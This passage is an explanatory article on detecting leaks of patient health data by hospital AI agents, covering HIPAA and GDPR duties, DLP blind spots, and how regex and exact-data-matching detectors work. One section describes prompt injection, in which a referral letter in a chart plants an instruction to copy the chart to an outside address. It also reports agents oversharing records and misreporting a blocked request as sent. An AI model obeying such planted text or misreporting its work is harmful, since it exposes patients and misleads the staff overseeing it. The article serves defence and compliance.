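# Detecting leaks of patient data by AI agents in healthcare

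## Patient data, AI agents and data loss prevention

Hospitals have begun to give AI agents access to patient records so that the agents can book appointments, prepare insurance paperwork and draft letters. Many hospitals also run data loss prevention software, which inspects information as people store, use or send it and raises an alert when a rule marks the contents as sensitive. This software may not detect an agent sending patient records where they should not go, because vendors designed most of it around employees and the routes they use, and agents have other routes. Some health organisations already face this problem. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites a survey for the security company Imprivata in which 28% had agents in production.

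### What counts as patient data, and as a leak

US law calls patient data protected health information (PHI). HHS, the US health department, uses the term for information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or gives a reasonable basis for identifying them. The information counts as PHI when it is held or transmitted by an organisation subject to the privacy law HIPAA, or by that organisation's contractor. Health insurers are subject to HIPAA, as are hospitals and doctors that file claims electronically.

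The "reasonable basis" wording covers text that contains no name or number. An invented patient, Maria Okafor, born 14 March 1961, record number 4071826, lives in a town of 2,400 people and has a rare inherited heart disease. A message with her name and record number identifies her, but a message about "a woman in her sixties" with that disease in that town very probably does too, since there may be only one. Contextual leakage is the disclosure of details that point to a person without a name or number.

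An agent is a language model that chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as record queries, email and file writing. A plain chatbot can disclose data only in its answer, but an agent can disclose it through several channels. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a privacy benchmark for multi-agent systems, lists seven: the final answer, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs and files.

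A leak occurs when patient information reaches a person or system not permitted to have it for that purpose. HHS explains that HIPAA allows a hospital to disclose PHI to get paid, so the hospital can send Maria's diagnosis to her own insurer, but emailing it to a different insurer would be a leak. Software that detects leaks therefore needs a rule about who may receive a diagnosis, as well as the ability to recognise one.

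Leaks are harder to define when data stays inside the hospital's own systems. El Yagoubi and colleagues define them strictly. Each of their test scenarios lists the fields that the task needs, and any other protected field that appears in a channel counts as a leak, even in a message between two trusted agents. They cite HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard and argue that every extra copy gives an intruder more to steal. They distinguish leaks from actual harm, which requires an unauthorised person to access or exploit the data. A hospital privacy officer might consider some of these internal leaks merely careless data handling, so readers need to know which standard a leak rate is based on.

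### One insurance request, step by step

Data loss prevention (DLP) is software that inspects data being stored, used or sent, and logs, warns about or blocks anything that matches its rules for sensitive data. It usually monitors the places where employees move information. Microsoft lists email, chat, cloud storage, web traffic and endpoints (employees' computers) for its data protection suite, Purview. The rules match keywords and number formats, among other things, and some use machine learning. A newer place to run DLP is the AI gateway, a relay between an organisation's applications and the companies that run the language models.

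Suppose Maria's cardiologist orders a heart scan and her insurer has to approve it first. This is prior authorisation, which Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost* (2026) ranks among the biggest administrative hassles in health care. Only 40% of these transactions are automated, and most of the rest go by phone, fax or manual entry, according to PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026). Prior authorisation is an obvious job for an agent, and the American Hospital Association (AHA) lists it as a use in *Amazon Introduces Agentic AI for Health Care Providers* (2026). Shroff's *PrescriberPoint AI agent automates prior authorization with 94.5% acceptance* (2026) describes a product already on offer that uses the health record to write replies to insurers.

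The agent first queries Maria's record. It needs the cardiologist's last note and perhaps one earlier scan report, but such queries tend to be broad. *Implementation and Evaluation of an AI-Based Prior Authorization Assistant* describes an assistant that Duke Health built for the same task, which extracts clinical notes, flowsheets, laboratory results, medication orders and active medications. If the hospital has authorised the agent to read Maria's chart, nothing has leaked so far. But a large part of the chart is now in the agent's working text, and any later step can pass it on.

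That text then goes to the language model, often on another company's servers, and a gateway can inspect it on the way. Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* describes a product that scans prompts and responses, including any tool inputs and results in the message body. It does not decode base64, a common way of packing a file into plain text, or follow links, so a scanned letter included in either form passes without inspection. A more basic problem is that an agent preparing Maria's request has to put PHI in its prompts, so a gateway rule that blocked all PHI would stop the work. Cloudflare applies the same rules to all traffic through a gateway and advises customers who need different rules to set up separate gateways.

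The agent then makes a tool call to the insurer's service for checking coverage, which needs a plan number and a procedure code. If the form also has a free-text box for supporting information, the agent may paste the whole cardiology note into it.

The agent then hands the drafting to a second agent, with a message explaining the job. This message can leak patient data. In an audit of real healthcare workflows, El Yagoubi and colleagues found a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. Any check of the final output would have missed the leak, because the scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation. Microsoft offers DLP for Agent 365, its platform for running agents, but it covers only traffic between agents and humans in Teams chat, shared files and email. DLP does not block traffic between two agents or between an agent and a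 tool, which is recorded in the audit log for later review.

The system also writes a log for its developers. If the log keeps every prompt in full, it contains much of Maria's chart, and anyone with access to the log can read it, including an outside monitoring firm if the hospital uses one. DLP that scans stored files could find the chart there, but only if someone has set it up to scan the place where the log is stored.

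Finally, the agent emails a two-page summary to the insurer. DLP suits this step best. It can check the message against its rules and compare the recipient with a list, then log the email, issue a warning or block it.

Data loss prevention (DLP) software checks an AI agent only if an administrator has included the agent in a policy. According to Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls*, DLP policies that cover only users and groups exclude agents without warning, and an agent outside the policy produces no entries in the DLP activity reports. An empty report can therefore mean either that nothing leaked or that the agent was not being checked. Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture* points out that new employees come under existing policies through the groups they join, but that nothing equivalent happens for new agents. Some agents cannot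 be included at all. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* shows DLP support for agents built in Copilot Studio but none for those in Security Copilot or Anthropic's Claude Enterprise. The same document adds that an agent can be active for months without policy coverage and without anyone being warned.

These limits are specific to one vendor, and they are changing. Microsoft's *MC1304291* (2026), a notice to customers, announced DLP checks on prompts to agents built in its Foundry service, starting in the middle of the year. But Microsoft's *MC1302905* (2026) reports that on 19 October the company paused a separate rollout that would have let developers build Purview's controls into their own agents.

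### Four ways a leak can arise

Sometimes an agent sends more patient data than it was asked for. Maria's insurer asks for her latest scan, and the agent also attaches her genetic test report, which names her brother. There was no attack, and the agent had all the permissions it needed. El Yagoubi and colleagues treat this as the baseline case, in which models give overly helpful responses or a framework passes on full context by default. Such leaks are difficult for DLP to catch because the hospital emails the insurer every day, and those emails normally contain medical data.

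A misconfigured permission causes a different kind of leak. Someone at the hospital has left a folder of cardiology letters open to all staff, and a billing clerk's agent quotes Maria's letter in answer to a routine question. The clerk might never have found the folder, but the agent searches everything it can access. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* warns that, without DLP policies, its Copilot assistant and agents process every document the user can access, whatever its classification. Because the permissions allowed the retrieval, there is no failed login or refused request to investigate.

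An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that the agent will read. Cloud Security Alliance's *Data Loss Prevention and Data Security Posture Management in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a malicious prompt in a patient's electronic record that leads to bad treatment advice. The same method could extract data. For example, a referral letter in Maria's chart might contain an instruction to copy the chart to an outside address. Web pages and replies from compromised online services can also contain such instructions. The attacker can even have the agent send the data in a form that the hospital's rules will not match.

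Staff may also leak patient data by using an AI tool that nobody approved. In October 2026 Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded patient data to such a tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). They were patients of its Bayview Medical Center (Colon, 2026, *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*). The upload itself is the leak in a case like this, even if no agent malfunctions. DLP has a fair chance of preventing an upload from a managed computer, but none if the worker uses a personal phone. Microsoft, for example, can warn or block people who paste sensitive data into outside AI sites from Windows machines enrolled in Purview.

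Staff also build their own tools with AI coding assistants. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that a code review covers only what someone submits. Checking that a vendor has signed the contract HIPAA requires likewise depends on someone reporting the connection first.

### How agents differ from employees

A clerk handling Maria's request might send one email and make two phone calls. El Yagoubi and colleagues estimate that an agent system can generate dozens of internal messages, tool calls and memory entries for a single task, and data can leak through each of them. The agent system can also finish the task before anyone has opened the first alert. Some newer DLP products learn what is normal for each user and flag departures from it. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of an administrator who opens research databases outside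 working hours and tries to download a large amount of data. An agent that reads hundreds of charts at three in the morning may be doing its assigned work, so these products have to learn separately what is normal for agents.

DLP also relies on the employee to react. When the software shows a pop-up warning, the employee either reconsiders or overrides it and types a justification. Agents in Microsoft's system receive no sign that DLP has blocked them, and Microsoft tells each agent's owner to monitor the alerts and work out how the block affected later steps. In Maria's case, the agent could record her request as sent even though the insurer never received it.

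For detection, the most important difference between an employee and an agent is that the agent rewrites text. An employee who leaks a record usually forwards, attaches or copies it, so the original wording survives. An agent routinely summarises, and may merge several documents into one reply, which Microsoft says can expose data in ways that DLP organised by channel does not cover. Confidentiality labels can also be lost, since new content from Agent 365 does not inherit them. Cloud Security Alliance lists swapping "carcinoma" for "malignancy" as a trick attackers use to get past DLP, and an agent asked for a plain-language summary makes the same kind of swap without an attacker. The summary might replace record number 4071826 with "the patient" and the birth date 14 March 1961 with "65", but a rare heart disease and a town of 2,400 people could still identify the patient.

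### Three measures of a detector

Three numbers describe how well a detector works. Imagine 1,000 outgoing messages, of which 100 contain sensitive data.

| | Sensitive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of sensitive items that the detector finds, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. A detector that flagged every message would have perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 100%, so a vendor's recall figure means little without the precision or the false-positive rate.

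Recall also depends on what the tester counted as an item. If each detail is an item, a detector that finds Maria's name, birth date and record number but misses her town and disease has a recall of 60%, and the two details it missed are enough to identify her.

A message can contain sensitive data without being a leak. Suppose that 90 of the 100 sensitive messages were proper requests to insurers and ten were leaks, and that the detector flags both kinds equally often. Its 125 alerts would then consist of eight leaks, 72 permitted messages and 45 messages with no PHI. Its precision would still be 64% for detecting PHI, but only about 6% for detecting leaks.

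## What health privacy law counts as a leak and requires hospitals to detect

HIPAA does not define a leak. Its Privacy Rule lists the purposes for which a hospital may use or disclose protected health information (PHI), and any other use or disclosure violates the rule. Its Breach Notification Rule sets out which violations the hospital must report, and its Security Rule requires safeguards for electronic PHI, including some monitoring. None of these rules requires a hospital to run data loss prevention (DLP) software. But a hospital that fails to notice a leak can still break the law, because the time limit for reporting the leak can start running before anyone knows about it.

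### How much data a task may use

The minimum necessary standard, in section 164.502(b) of the Privacy Rule, requires hospitals and their contractors to make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum needed for the purpose. It applies when a hospital uses PHI internally, discloses it, or requests it from another organisation covered by HIPAA. Exceptions include disclosures to the patient, those the patient has authorised in writing, and those that another law requires.

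The standard also exempts treatment, but only for disclosures to a health care provider and requests by one. If Maria's cardiologist refers her to a surgeon at another hospital, the cardiologist can send the surgeon her whole chart. An agent that reads her chart inside the hospital is using PHI, and the standard applies to internal uses even when they are for treatment. HHS lets hospitals give treating clinicians the full record if hospital policy says so and gives the reason. Data that a hospital sends to an insurer for prior authorisation does not qualify for the treatment exemption, because HIPAA classes prior authorisation as a payment activity.

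Section 164.514(d) sets out procedures for meeting the standard. The hospital has to identify which groups of staff need which kinds of PHI and limit their access accordingly. It needs a standard protocol for routine disclosures, such as requests to insurers, and has to review unusual ones individually. It may not use or disclose an entire medical record unless it has specifically justified doing so. An agent that retrieves all of Maria's notes, laboratory results and medication orders to get one scan approved comes close to using her entire record, and the hospital should have a written reason for allowing it.

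If an insurer asks for particular documents, the hospital may usually treat the request as the minimum necessary, if that is reasonable. This protects the hospital when its agent sends exactly what the insurer requested, but not when the agent adds an unrequested genetic test report.

HIPAA's test is looser than the one in *AgentLeak*, which counts every protected field the task doesn't need as a leak. HIPAA requires only reasonable efforts to limit data to the minimum necessary, so an agent could score badly on that benchmark while its hospital complied with the law. Network for Public Health Law's *The HIPAA Minimum Necessary Rule in the Age of Data Modernization* (2025) describes how, before agents were in use, automated reporting from electronic records had already led public health staff to question how much data was necessary.

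The rules on who may receive PHI are also changing. HHS published amendments to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026 that take effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The amendments let hospitals disclose PHI without the patient's authorisation to social services agencies, community organisations and similar bodies that help coordinate an individual's care, and organisations must comply by 19 July 2027, according to Gayed's *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (2026). An agent's email to a housing charity about Maria could then be lawful, but a DLP rule that accepts only insurers and hospitals as recipients would wrongly flag it.

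Patients can also have their electronic records sent to a health app of their choice. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that the amendments define these apps as ones that neither the hospital nor its contractors manage, and that they cut the time for answering a patient's request from 30 days to 15. The law may therefore require a hospital to send a whole chart to a consumer technology company. In its 2021 proposal for these amendments, HHS also sought to exempt some care coordination involving insurers from the minimum necessary standard. Hospitals need to check the final wording on that point before they set an agent's limits.

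### Contracts with AI vendors

A company that creates, receives, stores or transmits PHI on a hospital's behalf is a business associate, and HIPAA requires the hospital to have a written contract with it, called a business associate agreement. If the hospital's prompts contain PHI, the company that runs the language model is a business associate, and so is a gateway company that inspects those prompts or an outside firm that keeps the logs. Under HHS's 2016 guidance on cloud computing, even a storage company that holds only encrypted PHI and has no key is a business associate. Business associates need matching contracts with any subcontractors that handle the data.

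Without a contract, sending PHI to the vendor is a violation, whatever the vendor does with it. This is usually the legal problem when an employee pastes patient notes into an AI tool the hospital has not approved. DLP can help here because the rule is simply that no PHI may go to the tool's address.

A contract with the vendor makes it harder to tell what counts as a leak, because the hospital may then send the vendor some protected health information. The contract must state what the vendor may do with the data, and the vendor may do nothing else with it. If the contract permits only drafting letters to insurers, using the prompts to train a new model is a violation. The hospital's data loss prevention software would not detect this violation, because the data left through an approved connection and was misused afterwards.

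The vendor also has to report any use or disclosure that the contract does not allow, but only after becoming aware of it. HIPAA does not require the contract to specify how the vendor will look for leaks, how long it will keep records of tool calls, or whether the hospital can inspect them. A hospital that wants those terms has to negotiate them. The 2026 amendments may give it a chance to do so, since Pennic notes that they include an extended transition period for modifying qualifying contracts.

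### When a summary without a name is still patient data

De-identified information is no longer PHI, so an agent can send it anywhere without violating the Privacy Rule. Information counts as de-identified only if it meets one of two standards in section 164.514.

One standard, called safe harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, telephone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs, dates more exact than a year, and places smaller than a state, except for the first three digits of some ZIP codes. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

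The alternative is expert determination. Under the test quoted in John D. Cook's *HIPAA De-identification Expert*, the risk that an anticipated recipient could identify an individual must be "very small", even if the recipient combines the information with other reasonably available sources. The expert must document the methods and results. "Very small" has no set figure (Network for Public Health Law, 2020), and some experts put a time limit on their conclusions because the risk changes.

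Suppose an agent writes a summary that leaves out Maria's name and record number but describes a woman in her sixties from Maria's town, admitted on 9 June 2026, with the same rare inherited heart disease. The summary fails safe harbor for two reasons, because the town is smaller than a state and the admission date is more exact than a year. Unless an expert has approved the summary, the hospital has to treat it as PHI.

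If the agent replaces the town with the state and the date with "2026", none of the 18 identifiers remains, because the list doesn't include diseases or ages below 90. Whether the summary passes then depends on what the hospital knows. HIPAA Certify's *Safe Harbor Method HIPAA Guide* gives the example of a rare disease in a small community, which might still identify someone after all 18 identifiers are removed. The summary probably fails if Maria's cardiologist knows that she is the only patient in the state with this disease, but it passes if nobody at the hospital knows that, even though a neighbour might still recognise her.

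HHS's *Methods for De-identification of PHI* (2021) defines "actual knowledge" narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge. General awareness that researchers have re-identified people in other datasets is not enough. Under the guidance, de-identified data cannot include fragments of identifiers, such as a patient's initials or the last four digits of a social security number. The de-identification standard applies to free text as well as database fields.

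Expert determination could give a more sensible answer in Maria's case, because the expert considers who will receive the summary and what else they could look up. But an expert cannot review each message as an agent writes it, so the hospital would have to decide in advance which details the agent may include for which recipients, and ask the expert to assess those rules.

The Privacy Rule also has a middle category, the limited data set, which must omit names and record numbers but may include towns and exact dates. Hospitals can share it for research, public health or their own operations with a recipient that has signed a data use agreement. Maria's original summary, with the town and admission date, could qualify. The same text could therefore be lawful to email to a university research team but not to a drug company's sales office.

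### When a hospital must report a leak

The rules on reporting are in eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, part of the government's online code of regulations. A breach is an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that compromises the security or privacy of the information. The rule presumes that any such violation is a breach unless an exclusion applies or the hospital shows a low probability that someone has compromised the PHI. To show this, the hospital has to assess at least four factors. If an agent emailed Maria's summary to the wrong insurer, the assessment might run as follows:

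- **The information itself**, including how easily someone could re-identify the patient. The disease and the small town count against the hospital here, even without a name.
- **The recipient.** An insurer has its own duties under HIPAA, so the risk is lower than with a stranger.
- **Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the PHI.** The hospital needs evidence for this, such as the insurer's mail records.
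- **How far the hospital has reduced the risk**, for example by getting written confirmation that the insurer deleted the message.

The hospital could reasonably conclude that this email was not a reportable breach. That conclusion would be harder to support if the agent had posted the summary to a public website and nobody had recorded who visited the page. The burden of proof is on the hospital, so it may be unable to overcome the presumption of a breach if it cannot show whether anyone viewed the PHI.

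Sending more data than necessary can also be a breach. HHS said in 2013, when it introduced the current test, that violations of the minimum necessary standard may be breaches and that organisations need to assess them in the same way. The genetic report that Maria's agent attached without being asked would need an assessment even though it went to the right insurer.

The law excludes three kinds of incident. The first is unintentional access or use by staff or others acting under the hospital's authority, if it was in good faith and within the scope of that authority. The second is inadvertent disclosure between two people at the same organisation who are both authorised to access PHI. Neither of these exclusions applies if someone then uses or discloses the information improperly. The third is disclosure where the hospital believes in good faith that the recipient could not reasonably have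 retained the information.

These exclusions would probably cover many of the internal leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues count, if the data stayed within the hospital. But their wording refers to people. When a scheduling agent passes a full chart to a verification agent, a lawyer could argue that the exclusion should apply because both agents act for authorised staff. The meaning of "good faith" is less clear when no person chose to send the chart. The argument fails if the message goes through a company that has no contract with the hospital.

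The duty to notify applies only to "unsecured" PHI, which excludes data encrypted to the standard HHS specifies. This exclusion rarely covers leaks by agents, because an agent usually sends text that the recipient can read. Base64 does not count as encryption, because anyone can reverse it without a key.

A hospital must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 calendar days of discovering a breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must notify HHS at the same time. It must also notify prominent media outlets if more than 500 residents of one state are affected. Hospitals record breaches affecting fewer than 500 people and report them to HHS within 60 days of the end of the calendar year. A clerk who misdirects a letter usually affects one patient, but an agent with a wrong address in its instructions could affect hundreds before anyone intervenes.

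### Why missing a leak is a legal risk

The 60 days run from discovery, which the rule defines as the first day the hospital knew of the breach or "by exercising reasonable diligence would have" known of it. The period can therefore start before the hospital actually finds out. Another part of HIPAA, section 160.401, defines reasonable diligence as the business care and prudence expected of someone trying to meet a legal requirement in similar circumstances.

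In a hypothetical case, an agent emails PHI about several patients to a wrong address on 2 March. The DLP software raises an alert on 3 March, but nobody opens it. On 20 July a patient complains, and the hospital investigates. If the hospital counts from the complaint, it has until 18 September to notify everyone. But if HHS decides that a prudent hospital would have read the alert on the day it arrived, the deadline was 2 May, and the hospital was already 79 days late when the patient complained.

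A hospital therefore cannot extend its deadline by failing to look. The clause also affects hospitals that receive no alert. If a hospital relied on an empty DLP report for an agent that its DLP policies didn't cover, it would have to explain why it hadn't checked the coverage, since vendors such as Microsoft warn about such gaps. It would have a much stronger defence if it had covered the agent and tested the detector, but missed a leak because the agent had reworded a diagnosis. What counts as diligent will also change as better detectors become common.

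HHS enforces the deadline. In 2017 the Illinois hospital network Presence Health paid $475,000 to settle a case about late notification. That case involved paper records, and the delay came after the hospital had actually discovered the loss, so it did not test how much monitoring a hospital must do to count as diligent.

A hospital is considered to know about a breach if any of its staff do, other than the person who committed it. The same applies to the hospital's "agents", which here has the common-law meaning of people or companies acting for another under the other's control. An AI agent does not qualify. If its log records that it sent a chart to the wrong address, that alone does not mean the hospital knew, but the log does show what a diligent reviewer could have found.

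A hospital's deadline for telling patients about a breach at an AI vendor can depend on whether the vendor is legally the hospital's agent, which depends largely on how much control the hospital has over the vendor's work. Suppose the vendor discovers a breach on 3 March. It must tell the hospital by 2 May at the latest. If the vendor is an independent contractor that reports on 2 May, and the hospital could not reasonably have known earlier, the hospital has another 60 days, until 1 July, to tell patients. If the vendor is the hospital's legal agent, the hospital is treated as having known on 3 March and must tell patients by 2 May. Hospitals can reduce the risk of missing this deadline by requiring vendors to report breaches within a few days.

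### What the Security Rule requires of monitoring

Two provisions of the Security Rule deal directly with monitoring. Section 164.312(b), on audit controls, requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic PHI. Section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D) requires hospitals to regularly review records of system activity, such as audit logs and access reports. The rule does not mention DLP or specify how often hospitals must review the logs or what the logs must contain.

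Hospitals must base those choices on a risk analysis, which the rule also requires. That analysis should cover any agent with access to charts. If it shows that the agent could send PHI to outside services, the hospital has to reduce the risk to a reasonable level. It could do so by using DLP, restricting the agent to a short list of recipients, or having a staff member approve each message.

A traditional audit log records which account opened Maria's chart and when, but not that an agent later copied her cardiology note into a tool call. The audit requirement also covers the agent platform, because it uses electronic PHI, so the hospital needs some record of what the agent passed on. That record is another copy of the PHI that the hospital has to protect. The rule also requires a unique identifier for each user. If several agents share one account, a reviewer may not be able to tell which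 of them opened a chart.

HHS has penalised hospitals for not reviewing their logs. Memorial Healthcare System in Florida paid $5.5 million in 2017 after someone used a former employee's login unnoticed for about a year. HHS faulted Memorial for not regularly reviewing system activity despite having identified this risk in its own analyses.

DLP does appear in voluntary guidance. Under section 405(d) of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, HHS and industry experts publish ten cybersecurity practices for health organisations, including data protection and loss prevention. The volume for medium and large organisations describes DLP as a way to enforce rules on how staff use and send sensitive data. Hospitals don't have to follow this advice, but a 2021 law requires HHS, when deciding on fines and audits, to consider whether an organisation has had recognised security practices in place for the previous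 12 months, and the 405(d) practices count. They could also influence what HHS regards as reasonable diligence, since a large hospital would find it hard to call DLP an unusual precaution.

### The delayed revision and official statements on AI

HHS proposed a major revision of the Security Rule in January 2025. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* explains that the proposal would end the distinction between "required" measures and "addressable" ones, which organisations can replace or omit if they document a good reason. Hospitals would also have to keep a full inventory of their technology, monitor activity in their systems in real time, and alert staff to signs of unauthorised activity. Real-time monitoring would be far more demanding than the current duty to review logs regularly.

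The revision is not in force. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government now lists it as a "long-term action", having earlier projected a final rule for May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) stresses that the July 2027 date is only a projection. Clark Hill suggests that HHS may be reviewing the policy or considering a narrower version. Hospitals now choosing a detector for their agents should plan for the existing rule, which still requires at least regular review of logs.

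In its commentary on the proposal, HHS stated that HIPAA protects electronic PHI in AI training data and in AI models that a hospital maintains. It also expected a risk analysis to consider how much PHI an AI tool accesses, to whom the tool discloses it, and who receives the output. These questions apply well to agents, but the commentary covers AI tools in general and does not mention channels particular to agents, such as shared memory or messages to other agents. As commentary on a proposed rule, it is also not binding.

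Work that explicitly addresses AI agents has come from outside health regulation. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents, including against prompt injection, but this request for information creates no duties for hospitals.

### How European law differs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category. Article 9 prohibits its use unless an exception applies, such as providing medical care under a duty of confidentiality. Information is personal data under the GDPR if someone could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. The GDPR has no equivalent of HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers, so removing Maria's town and admission date would not make her record anonymous if someone could still identify her from her disease.

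The GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach is much shorter than HIPAA's. A hospital has to notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high. European regulators take "aware" to mean reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, and they expect hospitals to investigate possible breaches promptly. The GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, also call for measures to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred. A hospital that takes a week to review an alert could therefore have problems in Europe long before it risked missing the 60-day limit in the US.

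In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline for notifying the authority to 96 hours, and requiring notification only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk. The current rules stand unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt the change. Leaks of health data would often meet the higher threshold, so hospitals would mainly gain an extra day to work out what an agent had sent and to whom.

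## How the four kinds of detector work

A hospital can meet the legal deadlines for reporting a leak only if it learns of the leak. Data loss prevention (DLP) software checks text in four main ways. Pattern matching finds data by its format, and exact data matching compares text with values from the hospital's own records. Document fingerprinting recognises wording copied from known documents. Classifiers are models trained to categorise text by its content. Microsoft's Purview offers all four, and Microsoft is unusually open about their limits in its documentation.

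Maria Okafor's request for a heart scan shows how the methods differ. Suppose that her heart disease is hereditary amyloidosis, in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart, and that her town is called Alder Falls. The hospital's systems send these four texts:

- A request form: "Patient: Maria Okafor. DOB: 03/14/1961. MRN: 4071826. Diagnosis: hereditary amyloidosis." (MRN stands for medical record number.)
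- A sentence copied from the cardiologist's note: "Echocardiogram shows thickened left ventricular wall with preserved ejection fraction."
- A summary that an agent wrote: "Woman in her sixties from Alder Falls with an inherited condition that stiffens the heart."
- A harmless order for office supplies: "Order 5538204: 12 boxes of printer toner, invoice dated 03/14/2026."

### Pattern matching

Pattern matching usually relies on regular expressions, short formulas that describe a string of characters. In the common notation, `\d` stands for any digit and `\d{7}` for seven digits in a row. That expression matches Maria's record number, but it also matches seven digits inside a longer number, such as a barcode. Microsoft's *Implement Exact Data Match for precise matching* warns of the same problem with six digits and recommends adding `\b`, which marks the edge of a word. A hospital with seven-digit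 record numbers would use `\b\d{7}\b`.

The improved expression still matches 5538204 in the toner order. The digits alone don't distinguish a record number from an order number, a claim number or a local phone number written without a hyphen. *How do I create a custom regex for medical record numbers?*, a help page from the software vendor Spirion, warns that a pattern for eight-digit record numbers also matches dates, serial numbers and parts of ZIP codes.

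Some numbers include a checksum, a digit calculated from the others. Software can repeat the calculation and reject any number that fails. US doctors who prescribe controlled drugs, for example, have a Drug Enforcement Administration number, made up of two letters and seven digits. The software adds the first, third and fifth digits to twice the total of the second, fourth and sixth. The last digit of the sum must match the seventh digit. For AB1234563 the sum is 9 + 24 = 33, so the number passes. Spirion's *Are There Examples of RegEx for Common Health Information Data Types?* illustrates the format with AB1234567, which would fail. The check removes about 90% of accidental matches. Maria's record number has no checksum unless her hospital built one into its numbering, and US social security numbers have none.

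Without a checksum, the rule has to rely on nearby words. It can require a keyword such as "MRN" or "patient ID" within a set distance of the number. Spirion suggests 50 to 100 characters, and Microsoft's *Configure pattern-based sensitive data detection* suggests 300. The supporting text must fall entirely within that distance. In an example from Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types*, a name that straddles the limit does not count.

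The details of these rules can greatly affect a detector's results. Google Cloud's *Customizing match likelihood* shows how to detect record numbers in the form 123-4-56789. The number alone rates as "possible", and "MRN" just before it raises the rating to "very likely". But the sample code searches only the ten characters before the number for "MRN" or "medical", so in "Medical record number 123-4-56789" the word "medical" is too far away to raise the rating. The sample code also accepts only the digits 1 to 9, although the explanation on the same page includes zero. A hospital that copied the code unchanged would miss about 61% of randomly assigned nine-digit numbers, the share with at least one zero.

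Purview gives each match a high, medium or low confidence level, depending on how much evidence supports it. Microsoft's *U.S. social security number (SSN)* rule always requires a keyword such as "SSN" within 300 characters. A number that fits the format in use before mid-2011 gets high confidence if it has dashes or spaces, and medium confidence if it doesn't. Numbers that fit only the later, randomised format get low confidence, even with dashes. An adult born in 1961, like Maria, would normally have a number in the older format. Many patients at a children's hospital would have numbers in the later format, so a policy that acted only on high-confidence matches could miss theirs.

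The administrator also decides how many matches a message needs before the rule fires. Microsoft suggests a count of five to ten for high-confidence patterns and 20 or more for low-confidence ones. These settings can catch a spreadsheet of many patients, but they would miss Maria's request form, which has only one record number. If the software counts matches in each message separately, an agent could send 40 emails, each about a different patient, without reaching the threshold. Microsoft advises a lower count where even one match matters, but a lower count causes more false alarms.

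Birth dates are harder to detect than record numbers because so many other dates appear in text. Microsoft warns that a date pattern alone will match email headers and timestamps, and recommends also requiring a keyword such as "DOB". The rule also needs a separate pattern for each date format, since one written for "03/14/1961" will miss "14 March 1961".

Disease names have no standard format that a pattern could match, so the rule needs a list of them. Purview lets hospitals load their own lists and has ready-made detectors for medical terms. A list containing "hereditary amyloidosis" would find the disease in the request form but not in the agent's summary, which describes it in other words. Diagnosis codes do have a standard format. For example, E85.2 is the US code for hereditary amyloidosis of unspecified type. But some codes have only three characters, and a pattern that allows for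 those will also match "B12", the vitamin.

When the rules require keywords, they flag the record number and birth date in Maria's request form but not the toner order. They find no identifier in the copied sentence or the summary, although a list of medical terms might match "echocardiogram". The alert on the form depends on the form's labels. If the agent discloses the same record number in an email as "Ms Okafor (4071826)", the rule does not fire because the keyword is missing.

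Microsoft has also begun to apply these patterns to prompts for its Copilot assistant. According to Microsoft, the check evaluates the text a user types, before Copilot processes it. If a clerk types "prepare the scan request for my two o'clock patient", the text contains no patient data for the check to find.

### Exact data matching

Exact data matching distinguishes patients' numbers from others that look alike by checking them against a list of the hospital's patients. *Microsoft Purview- Paint By Numbers Series (Part 1c)* (Havens, 2022) explains that not every nine-digit number is a social security number, and not every social security number belongs to one of the organisation's patients.

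The hospital first exports a table with one row per patient. A sample in Microsoft's *Create the schema for exact data match based sensitive information types* has columns for patient ID, record number, first and last name, social security number, phone number, date of birth, gender and address. Purview accepts up to 100 million rows and 32 columns, according to Microsoft's *Export source data for exact data match based sensitive information types*.

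A program then replaces every value in the table with a hash, a string of characters calculated from the value. The same value always gives the same hash, but nobody can run the calculation backwards. The program also adds a salt, an extra value that stops an intruder from using a ready-made list of hashes. The hospital uploads only the hashes. Microsoft recommends hashing on one computer and uploading from another, so the readable table is never on a machine connected to the internet.

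The hashed table still needs protection. There are only ten million possible seven-digit record numbers, so anyone who obtained both the hashes and the salt could hash every number and see which results appear in the table.

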